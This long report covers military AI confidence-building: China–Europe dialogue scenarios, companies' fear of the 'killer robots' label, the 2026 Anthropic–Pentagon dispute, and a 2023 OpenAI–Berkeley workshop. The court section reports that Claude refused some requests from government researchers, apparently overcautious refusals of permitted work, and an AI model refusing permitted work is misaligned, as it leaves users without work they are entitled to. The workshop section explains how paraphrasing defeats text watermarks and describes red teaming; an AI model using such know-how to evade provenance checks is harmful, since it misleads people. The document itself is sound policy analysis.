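It is unclear who would call whom. The skipper may have reached the coastguard, while the frigate's officers would look for someone in the Chinese navy. The European frigate answers to its national government, so a Chinese official who called Brussels would lose an hour. The experts are right to worry about procedures "across agencies" as well as countries, because the message could get lost inside one government before it reached the other. The two sides would need contacts on duty at night, a common language, and an agreed first message. Each would also need to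 know whether the person who answers can speak without first getting permission, which is where the US–China crisis line failed in 2023.

If the ship were Chinese and the boat European, the Europeans would need the same answers from the Chinese navy.

China and Europe have no sea border to dispute, so the case is less urgent for them than for others, and probably easier to discuss frankly. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *HD's impact in 2024* (2025) reports that Chinese and Philippine coastguard and naval vessels clashed that year over two shoals. HD has run informal talks between coastguards in the South China Sea since 2015, and in 2024 it helped to prepare an official dialogue between them on communication at sea. It also brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss how unmanned naval vessels could cause unintended escalation. HD could take a good idea from the China-Europe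 group about the first phone call after a misidentification to these other talks, but nothing public shows that it has done so.

### The weapon that hit the wrong target

In the land scenario, an AI-enabled weapon has unintended consequences in a conflict zone. CISS's account of the second round places both scenarios in peacetime, so the group may have changed this one later. The main fear in peacetime is that an accident starts a war, but if one is already under way, the harder question may be who is responsible for the deaths the accident causes.

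The experts considered whether responsibility could lie with the system and its algorithm, the operator, or the people who oversaw the decision. They also wanted to keep technical design standards separate from operational policies.

Suppose a government fighting a rebellion has bought armed drones from a Chinese manufacturer. The drones circle an area and pick out military vehicles for an operator to approve as targets. One picks out a truck in an aid convoy, the operator approves the strike within seconds, and it kills two European aid workers.

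The software, the operator or the commander may have been at fault, or all three. The software may have failed because its developers had no pictures of lorries with that kind of canvas cover. The operator may have approved a target without looking at the image. The commander may have sent a drone built for open desert to watch a road that aid convoys use every day.

The remedy depends on the explanation. A design standard might require the drone to show the operator a clear image and wait at least 20 seconds. An operational policy might forbid its use within three kilometres of an aid route. Clearer images of lorries would not have helped if the commander was going to ignore the route anyway.

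The information is also split between the manufacturer, which knows how the drone chooses vehicles and what the tests covered, and the government that bought the drone, which knows what orders the commander gave. If a European government asked Beijing for an explanation, it might hear that the drone had worked as designed, which could be true but would leave most of the question unanswered. To answer the rest, it would need the manufacturer's operating limits, the buyer's rules for approving a strike, and the record of what the operator saw. It would also want to know whether other buyers of the same drone had received a warning.

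China would need similar information if a European drone killed Chinese engineers. Neither could get it all from the other's defence ministry.

In Seoul, the experts agreed that AI weapons may change how wars are fought but do not change the basic principles of the laws of war. They called for stricter standards for identifying targets, clear responsibility and a "human in the loop". The drone in the example had a human in the loop, but a standard would still have to settle whether the operator had the time and information to refuse. The published accounts do not cover this question.

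### The 2026 summary and its advice

The English summary is dated April 2026, and CISS put it online on 18 June. It advises a "phased and incremental" approach to confidence-building. The first priority is to address core technical risks, such as bias and unreliability, and to reduce misunderstandings caused by different technical approaches. At the same time, countries should cooperate on identifying risks and exchange information so they can respond in time to incidents and serious vulnerabilities. The summary doesn't set dates or criteria for deciding when a phase is complete.

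The order is open to question. Each military must solve problems of bias and reliability largely by itself, and it will be reluctant to show a rival how much progress it has made. A contact point for accidents requires much less disclosure. Romansky argues that exchanging information can be useful even when nobody can verify it, which would be a reason to start with the contact point. In the case of the fishing boat, a phone number would have helped on the first day, but improving the training data might take years.

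According to the summary, the leading role of private companies speeds up innovation, but it may weaken states' direct control over critical technologies and makes it harder to coordinate rules across borders, so that "traditional state-centric governance models face structural challenges". The two accidents illustrate these problems. A navy that bought its software may be unable to explain a misidentification without the supplier, and a supplier's update could invalidate what the navy had told a foreign government about its tests. The experts want a form of governance that includes both governments and companies, with a clearer division of responsibility between them, but they do not propose how to divide it. The summary does not include the company representatives' views on the idea.

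The experts also recommend inviting representatives of "defense, foreign policy, and governance institutions" to the dialogue as observers. The Chinese version is vaguer, with only "official representatives" to be invited where appropriate. Under either version, the talks would move towards Track 1.5.

An official who had watched experts argue over the fishing boat scenario would understand the problem better than one who had read a memo about it. But participants usually speak less candidly with officials in the room, so it might be a reasonable compromise to have officials observe only the last session, once the group has its proposals ready.

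In 2024 HD held a separate dialogue for officials from what it calls "geopolitically diverse states" on the risks of military AI. Before the Seoul conference, it also ran forecasting exercises in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago with officials from more than 50 countries.

CISS has its own contacts with government. Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, commission research from it. According to CISS (2026), its delegation met China's disarmament ambassador, as well as Swiss and Dutch diplomats who work on AI, during a visit to Geneva in June 2026. The information exchanged through these contacts is not public.

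The summary is nearly useless for learning how China or a European country tests and uses military AI. It names no participant, weapon or national procedure. It states that the two sides had different priorities and views on some issues, but does not identify them. Leaving out these details may have been necessary to get both conveners to publish anything. The participants could have learned far more in the discussions, and a few probably did, but Romansky observes that security concerns also make technical experts less able and willing to work with people from rival states. Without such experts, a group can work out what it needs to know about a ship's software and still have nobody who can answer its questions.

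The dialogue has since turned to other dangers, as have the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and the INHR dialogue. CISS (2026) reports that at the fifth round, in Munich on 10 February 2026, more than 20 experts discussed the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors and compared the risks of open and closed models. They also discussed how countries might monitor and report AI incidents, a subject carried over from the accident scenarios. By June, when the conveners met in Geneva to prepare the next round, CISS was describing the dialogue's subject as "AI Safety and Governance" instead of "International Security".

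## Why technology companies fear being called makers of killer robots

Some of the dialogues with Chinese experts have included people from business, but the conveners have not named any companies. One likely reason is that technology firms fear being associated with "killer robots". That fear was reasonable in 2018, but by 2026 American AI developers had at least as much reason to fear the Pentagon, which had blacklisted one of its own suppliers for refusing to allow two uses of the company's software.

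### The campaign and the pledges

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013 to win a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and scientists who consider these weapons a grave danger call them "killer robots" (Fortune, 2021). The phrase is memorable but imprecise. In public argument, it can refer to anything from a drone that hunts people unaided to software that sorts a drone's video for a human analyst, so a company that makes only the software may be accused of making killer robots.

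The campaign has sought support from technology firms as well as criticising them. Stop Killer Robots' *Tech workers and killer robots* invites workers and companies to help push for a treaty, and many in the industry already shared the aim. In August 2017 Elon Musk and 115 other founders of AI and robotics companies called for diplomatic action against fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017). A year later Google DeepMind signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The pledge asked governments for strong international laws against such weapons and asked companies to sign up too, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018).

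IEEE Spectrum's *Industry urges United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons* cited a standard objection to a ban, that very little separates commercial from military technology. For example, a camera system that recognises pedestrians can also recognise soldiers. This overlap makes even firms that have never sold anything to an army fear being called makers of killer robots.

### Google and Project Maven

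In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a programme that used software to find objects in drone footage, and Google supplied image recognition for it. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. That June, managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract. The company then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

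In a September 2017 email later published by the New York Times, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the deal. She thought weaponised AI was perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field and that journalists would use it to damage Google. The software only flagged objects for people to look at, but this did not calm the staff.

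Google's withdrawal may have repaired relations with its staff, but the programme continued and the military still got the technology. Palantir, an American data company, took on much of the work, and its Maven Smart System now helps commanders analyse a battlefield and identify targets. The US military and NATO use it. Poland signed a five-year deal for it on 27 November 2026, worth about $300 million, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, cites press reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Maven during operations in Iran.

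### What the label costs a company

The most obvious risk is losing staff, because researchers whom every rival wants to hire can resign on principle and easily find other work. Hiebert reports that the executive who led OpenAI's robotics team quit in protest within days of the company's 2026 Pentagon deal. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. The effect on recruitment is harder to see because nobody counts people who choose not to apply.

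Customers and business partners can also leave, even if the company itself makes no weapons. In 2025 several bands, including Massive Attack and Deerhoof, decided to leave Spotify because the investment firm of its founder, Daniel Ek, had led a €600 million funding round for Helsing, a German maker of military AI and strike drones. A consumer business is much more exposed to this kind of anger than an arms maker such as Helsing, which does not depend on musicians.

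Investors are divided. Some funds exclude weapons makers, and groups that promote ethical investment joined the filings supporting Anthropic. But Hiebert observes that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon has given momentum to defence start-ups that want to put AI into weapons. The reputation that a chatbot company fears may help these start-ups raise money.

Attending a meeting on military AI can look like proof that a company works on weapons, even though attending involves no weapon or contract. Suppose a company that makes a popular chatbot sends an engineer to a private dialogue in Munich to explain why language models are bad at identifying targets. If someone leaks the list of participants, employees who believed that the company did no weapons work will read that it joined closed talks with retired generals about autonomous weapons.

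The company could say that its engineer went to warn people. But the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants speak frankly, would prevent it from naming anyone who heard her, and it might have trouble showing that the rest of the meeting was equally innocent. If the retired generals were Chinese, politicians in Washington might also accuse the company of helping a rival.

Judging by how angrily staff and customers have reacted to military contracts and investments, a cautious communications department would have reason to decline an invitation to a dialogue, though a seminar might well provoke less anger.

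### The companies loosen their rules

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but still forbade using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. In February 2025 Google deleted the promise about weapons from its AI principles. In the announcement, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should support national security by working with governments that share their values. Musk's company xAI now supplies its Grok model for US military use.

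Neither OpenAI nor Google reversed course as Google had in 2018. The companies still took care to say that they would not build autonomous weapons, or at least not yet, so the stigma remained. But it now applied to a few extreme military uses rather than to military work in general, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over which uses those were.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic demanded

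Anthropic was already a willing military supplier. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses.

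The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In autumn 2025 they discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

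Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. His objection to surveillance was more a matter of principle, because he thought AI had made possible a kind of spying that the law had not caught up with.

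The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to DW. The department's concern was who makes military decisions, and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Hegseth's complaint would be serious if commanders had to call the company during a battle, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

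On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

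Amodei refused in public on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

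OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are nearly the same as those over which Anthropic had lost its contracts, but OpenAI secured them differently.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes". It forbids the AI system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy requires reviews and testing for autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so this clause alone forbids little. OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The model stays in the cloud, where the company runs its own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee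 its use. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs software on board, which OpenAI does not supply.

This is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link. It matters less if a model in the cloud draws up a list of targets before the drone takes off, although OpenAI could object that this breaks its rule on automated decisions. OpenAI also told the government that it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

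### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The statute before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found no sign that Anthropic would do so, or that it could, since it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

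On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second statute covers the risk that "any person" may interfere with a system, and that the majority read it as not requiring malice. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had questioned whether its terms covered one military operation. The judges accepted that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this statute required malice too.

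The difference between the statutes explains much of the split, but the courts also interpreted the same events differently. Lin noted that the refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also accepted evidence that the company had no objection to the military operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals judges thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

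Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the designation that the appeals court upheld lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December.

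Michael has not softened his position. "They're definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War," he told CNBC on 20 November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", which is much broader than the two refusals in the court record. Anthropic has better relations with the rest of the government. On 3 December it joined OpenAI, Google and others at a meeting with the administration's AI task force about a separate accord on model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

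The case matters for unofficial dialogues on testing military AI because they need people who can discuss how models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". If Lin is right about the motive, a company that discusses such failures in public may be punished for it. If the appeals court is right, companies may speak freely but should be careful about what they refuse to sign. Even then, few general counsels would feel reassured enough to send an engineer to meet Chinese experts.

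### Which firms the label still keeps away

The label barely affects defence firms. Palantir, Helsing and Anduril, an American maker of autonomous drones, advertise their military work, so their staff learn nothing new when the companies appear at a conference on weapons. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said at the signing of the Polish deal that someone would always oppose the company.

Smaller military suppliers can be frank about the technology's limits. At a public discussion described by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Arnaud Valli of Comand AI warned that developers may lose touch with battlefield realities. David Sully, the chief executive of Advai, said that current AI systems "fail constantly". People like these could be useful in a dialogue on testing. Secrecy or the lack of an invitation is more likely to keep such firms out than fear of the "killer robots"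 label. Politics is also an obstacle in the US–China talks, since Beijing has sanctioned American arms makers over sales to Taiwan.

General AI developers with military contracts, such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and (until the ban) Anthropic, are less comfortable with being called makers of killer robots because they also sell to the public. The label still influences what they are willing to sign, but it no longer keeps them out of every meeting. OpenAI agreed to join a Pentagon working group with other AI developers and cloud providers. Companies have also spoken at United Nations meetings, and in 2023 OpenAI hosted a workshop with Berkeley on confidence-building measures for AI.

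In November 2026 Caroline Zier, who leads strategic initiatives on national security at OpenAI, spoke at a Washington conference on military AI competition between the United States and China. She did not seem worried about being seen there. Her advice about talks with China was to "be very aware of what information you are able to expect in return", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Zier came to OpenAI from the Pentagon, where she had been deputy chief of staff to the secretary. AI companies employ more people with that background than they did in 2018, and such people are used to these meetings.

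Some firms still refuse all weapons work, though hardly any of the large American AI developers do. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies, including the Chinese firm Unitree, promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. The "killer robots" label still gives companies like these a strong reason to stay away from the dialogues, because they market themselves partly on their refusal, and joining a dialogue with arms buyers would cast doubt on it. If they did attend, they could argue for limits, as the campaigners would like, and describe how customers misuse or modify commercial machines, but they could say little about how armies test their weapons.

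So fear of the "killer robots" label most strongly deters the companies that know least about military practice. It does little to explain Palantir's absence from the dialogues, and only partly explains OpenAI's.

### Other reasons to stay away

For an American developer in 2026, the fear of angering a government customer is probably the strongest reason. After Hegseth's announcement, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the full restrictions stood. It has survived well enough to go public at "almost $2 trillion", as Michael's interviewer put it, but a smaller firm with one large military contract could not count on surviving. A dialogue with Chinese experts brings in no revenue, so even a small risk of offending the Pentagon may be enough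 to keep a company away.

Chinese companies face a similar problem. The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese Military Companies", and Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of them on that list. A Chinese AI firm that sent an engineer to a meeting on military AI might worry that someone in Washington would cite it as evidence of military ties. It would presumably also need to know that its own government approved.

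Client confidentiality limits what a supplier can say in these dialogues. Engineers with security clearances cannot describe classified work, least of all to foreigners. Some suppliers also know less than outsiders might expect. According to the California court, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and the Pentagon and cloud providers tested each model without the company's supervision. An Anthropic engineer could have explained how Claude tends to fail, but not how the military was using it or whether it had passed the military's tests. OpenAI's cleared engineers may know more about both but are the least free to discuss them.

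Export controls add a legal risk. Under American rules, telling a foreigner about controlled technology can count as an export, even in an informal conversation. Published research is generally exempt, so an engineer who discusses only published papers should be safe. But the most useful discussions tend to go beyond those papers, and an engineer cannot consult a lawyer before answering a follow-up question.

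Companies also risk revealing trade secrets to competitors, because a detailed account of how a model fails can show how its developer trained it. Suppliers are already unsure which intellectual property rights their own governments will claim, which gives them another reason to keep their methods secret. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflict in the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring intellectual property in military AI.

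Competition law becomes a concern when several developers meet at a dialogue. If three of them agreed there not to sell models for autonomous weapons, campaigners would applaud, but a government lawyer might call the agreement a boycott by competitors who should be deciding separately. The legal risk is much smaller if they only compare ways of testing a model and make no promises about sales or prices.

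Companies are also absent for more mundane reasons. A round of dialogue takes several days of a highly paid engineer's time and offers the employer little in return. Most organizers are think tanks with contacts among former officials and academics, and they may not have invited companies.

### When staying away is reasonable

Some critics would welcome technology companies staying out of military AI entirely. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom told the United Nations that governance cannot match the profits and power that developers seek, and that prohibiting the military use of AI is the only responsible course. On that view, people who meet to discuss how to test weapons properly have already accepted that the weapons will be built, when the main question is whether they should be.

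A less absolute criticism is that talks make weapons work look respectable. Companies took part in a 2023 international summit on military AI that ended in a non-binding "call to action". Gizmodo reported that rights groups dismissed the results as "feeble" window dressing. An arms company can advertise its attendance at such an event even if it has not changed its products. Private dialogues offer less publicity, but a firm could still tell a parliament that it was helping to write the rules.

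Companies' favourite limit, a refusal to power "fully autonomous" weapons, is also open to criticism. The LessWrong essay *AI companies and the 99 lethal autonomous weapons myth* calls this focus a sleight of hand, because software can automate nearly every step of an attack as long as a person agrees to press the button. Claude's reported use in Maven to plan strikes in Iran, for example, was compatible with Anthropic's refusal to power autonomous weapons because people still made the decisions. Common Dreams quoted a commentator praising the company for opposing "autonomous killer robots", and readers could easily have missed how much military work it was doing.

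These objections are strongest when a company only has to attend and say that it supports human control. The critics are right that the company then gains more than anyone else does. The objections are less convincing about a closed meeting where an engineer has to explain how often operators overrule her system, or why it mistakes fishing boats for warships. Her answers could embarrass her employer and would give it nothing to use in its publicity.

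A company can refuse to sell its models for use in weapons and still take part in dialogues. A developer that believes its model will kill the wrong people has good reason to keep it out of weapons. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, fears a "race to the bottom" if governments reward the first company willing to cross an ethical line. The developer's reasons for refusing would be useful to experts from other countries, especially if their own armed forces are about to buy something similar.

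## The 2023 workshop that OpenAI hosted with Berkeley

In 2023, when it still banned all military use of its models, OpenAI helped run a workshop on AI and international conflict. Its geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, invited people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants gave presentations, then split into small groups to design confidence-building measures for foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), published that August, presents the results.

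Ten of the 23 named authors worked for AI companies: five at OpenAI, two at Anthropic, two at Hugging Face (a platform for sharing models) and one at Microsoft. Seven came from Berkeley and six from think tanks and research centres. None lists a government affiliation, so the government participants were presumably among those who chose to remain anonymous.

None of the authors' employers is a Chinese institution. An anonymous participant could have been Chinese, but nothing suggests it. The workshop was therefore a meeting of mostly American experts working out what rivals might do, which is much easier for a company to join than a dialogue between rivals. The authors also stated that they did not speak for their employers.

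### What states and companies could each do

One of the measures is a crisis hotline, which only states could set up. They would use it to establish who or what had caused an incident. Shoker and colleagues illustrate how difficult this can be with the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but said nothing because he trusted the cruiser's more advanced Aegis air-defence system over his own judgement.

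A hotline would have been too slow to save the airliner, but it could have helped Iran find out afterwards how the mistake had happened, if Washington knew and was willing to say. If the system had run on a foundation model, the Pentagon might have had to ask the model's supplier what went wrong before it could answer.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* acknowledges that a hotline works only if the other side answers, and cites the Chinese spy balloon incident, which is also a problem for later proposals. It adds that in a world with three major military powers, one could exploit crisis communication between the other two.

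Companies and states could both share reports of AI incidents. AI developers could start by meeting informally among themselves, and an international body could later collect reports, as computer emergency response teams do for cyberattacks. Public databases of AI incidents already existed in 2023, but they contained mainly press investigations. The participants could not settle what counts as an incident, why anyone would report one, or how to check a report without exposing trade secrets and users' data. Other industries use anonymised reports, trusted third parties and security audits.

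They suggested two possible categories: dangerous new capabilities, such as a model that can design a biochemical agent, and large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. Neither covers an ordinary failure, such as a frigate's software mistaking a fishing boat for an attack craft. Yet their own example of a military accident is of this kind. In 2017, confusion over new touchscreen controls on the USS *John S. McCain* contributed to a collision that killed ten sailors.

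A developer can publish a system card without anyone else's cooperation. The card describes a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Readers learn something about how the model fails without getting access to it. For military uses, the workshop proceedings suggest that the card also cover the risk that operators trust the system too much.

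However, outsiders often cannot check a system card. Many cards describe the base model, while the public can use only a version the company has trained further. A rival could also exaggerate or understate its model's abilities. Policymakers rarely visit the code-sharing websites where many cards appear.

Developers can also mark what their models produce, either by attaching a cryptographic record that shows which model made a file and how it was edited, or by hiding a statistical pattern, known as a watermark, in the output. Suppose a secret rule labels half of all words "green", and the model is adjusted to use these words often enough that a 100-word passage contains 75 of them. Ordinary text would reach 75 by chance in fewer than one passage in a million. If someone then rewrites 60 of the words without knowing the rule, the count falls to about 60, which ordinary text reaches about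 once in 35 passages. A short message is hard to identify even if nobody rewrites it. An order to surrender might have only 20 words, and ordinary text of that length contains 15 or more green words about once in 50 passages.

Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks and that compressing an image can remove some image watermarks. People can also add a watermark to authentic material, which could let a government dismiss a genuine recording of an atrocity as AI-generated. Even so, states could unilaterally promise to mark the AI-generated material they use in diplomacy and security. Shoker and colleagues doubt that all states would want to, since states often value a technology because others cannot trace its use.

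Joint red teaming and table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis, suit mixed groups. Red teaming a language model requires little background in machine learning, so diplomats could take part. The workshop proceedings cite Locked Shields, a NATO-linked cyber exercise attended by more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. They also recommend table-top exercises between competitors in Track 2 settings, where each side may learn which scenarios the other has not considered, but warn that even a simulation can be difficult to organise when trust is low.

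The last measure is mainly for developers, who could share the datasets and tests they use to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Small companies that cannot afford many outside experts would benefit most. To avoid falling under American export rules, many labs test their models only on information that those rules do not control. Refusals also protect only against dangers that somebody has already identified.

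### The proposal about testing

Another proposal appears in the proceedings but not in the summary list. States could share their procedures for making sure their AI systems are safe, including baseline tests and minimum performance standards. They could reveal even less by naming only the people who must approve a worrying system, or by defining which capabilities need their approval.

This is the most useful idea in the document for learning how a rival tests military AI. It is close to what Kahl proposed two years later and to several practices in the INHR and CNAS white paper. It may be absent from the list because it applies to any military AI, while the workshop was about foundation models. A company also could not carry it out alone. OpenAI cannot publish the Pentagon's approval rules, though a supplier could publish the tests it ran before delivery.

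The workshop proceedings are optimistic that rivals can share this sort of knowledge safely, on the grounds that performance and safety are separate lines of research. A model can become more capable without becoming safer, and companies already publish safety tools, which they would not do if the tools helped competitors. The distinction is reasonable for a test of whether a chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making, but less convincing for weapons such as the air-defence classifier, where safety and performance are hard to separate.

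Governments would also need a reason to take part. Some participants suggested that states that accept monitoring could gain access to shared testing facilities, then to data and subsidies. The workshop paper acknowledges that these incentives may not tempt the United States or China, which already have plenty of data.

### Why companies could attend, and what the workshop left out

The workshop was about the effect of foundation models on international security, so company researchers could attend as experts on how models fail, without presenting themselves as arms suppliers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Konaev and Lohn, 2023), a notice from the Georgetown research centre where both worked, describes the proceedings as a report about "the safety of AI systems". In *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, however, Founders Pledge, one of the Berkeley lab's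 funders, counts its grant to the lab as part of its work on military AI.

The proceedings discuss military uses, such as a model that introduces errors while summarising surveillance data. A footnote cites products that Palantir and Scale AI were marketing to defence customers, but neither company has a named author. The companies with authors therefore helped to propose rules for military AI without the visible involvement of the firms most openly selling it.

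That was consistent with OpenAI's policy at the time. Sarah Shoker, the proceedings' lead author, recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the company banned all military use when she joined in 2021. It dropped the general ban in January 2024, less than six months after the proceedings came out.

The workshop did not address what happens when an AI developer becomes a military supplier. A developer that promises to share information about incidents may learn of a failure only from a customer who wants it kept secret. Its public system card may not cover the version the military uses, and a foreign government has no obvious way to tell whether the developer or the military is responsible for the missing information.

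Shoker has since sharply criticized this secrecy. She left OpenAI in June 2025 and argued in early 2026 that the big developers have no coherent policies on military use and leave their public rules vague so that their leaders can keep their options open. She discusses a Bloomberg report on a Pentagon drone swarm trial that used OpenAI's open models. The company said the use would have to comply with its policy. Shoker points out that compliance depends on whether a tool that turns speech into digital commands counts as helping to build a weapon.

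A rival would want to know whether that tool confuses "hold fire" with "fire" over a noisy radio. The public model card for the underlying model would probably not include this. The engineers who adapted the model might know, but if they attended a dialogue only as experts on AI safety, other participants might not think to ask them about the drones.

Also in 2023, shortly after the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems, CNAS held a workshop in Washington on confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous weapons. Experts from leading AI labs took part alongside defence officials, serving officers and academics, according to Founders Pledge, which helped fund the workshop. Their participation suggests that companies did not attend the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop only because it avoided weapons.

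The participants divided into groups and played out a crisis set in 2030, in which Chinese live-fire exercises near the Spratly Islands drew in American ships and large numbers of autonomous systems. Each group had to imagine how different measures agreed beforehand would change what happened. Some participants had recently taken part in a US–China Track 2 dialogue and told the others what they thought China might accept.

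So staff of leading AI labs were willing to discuss autonomous weapons, even with officers in the room. But the CNAS workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, and the labs' names are not public, whereas the Berkeley document, which is about safety, lists its authors and their employers. Two meetings are too few to establish a pattern, but anonymity may matter to companies as much as the choice of subject.

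### What has happened to the measures

The workshop produced a list of measures but no plan for carrying them out, as its conveners acknowledged. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary published a month after the proceedings, Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) wrote that each measure still needed a timetable, a division of labour between companies and governments, and named people with authority to maintain it.

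Red teaming was the first measure to advance. In August 2023, several AI companies worked with the White House on a public exercise at the DefCon hacker convention, where visitors tried to provoke unwanted behavior from their models. By March 2024, the conveners were writing openly about military AI. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2024) proposed that states exchange the results of red teaming and evaluations, much as nuclear powers exchange data on missile launches. It suggested starting with the countries that had signed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI and, if trust grew, later exchanging the prompts their testers had used.

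The reason given for disclosing faults early matches the lesson of the Green-Land role-play that a government that blames an accident on a malfunction is easier to believe if it disclosed the weakness beforehand. The article does not settle how to disclose faults without helping an attacker. It acknowledges that tests reveal only part of what a large model can do.

Progress on incident sharing has been slower. In 2023 leading companies promised the White House that they would work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) sensibly counts this promise as kept only if companies share more with one another than they publish, so a public system card would not qualify. Three years after the promise, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still called for information sharing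 to move beyond "high-level promises of cooperation". It recommends a dedicated organisation with its own staff and clear rules, which is close to the workshop's idea.

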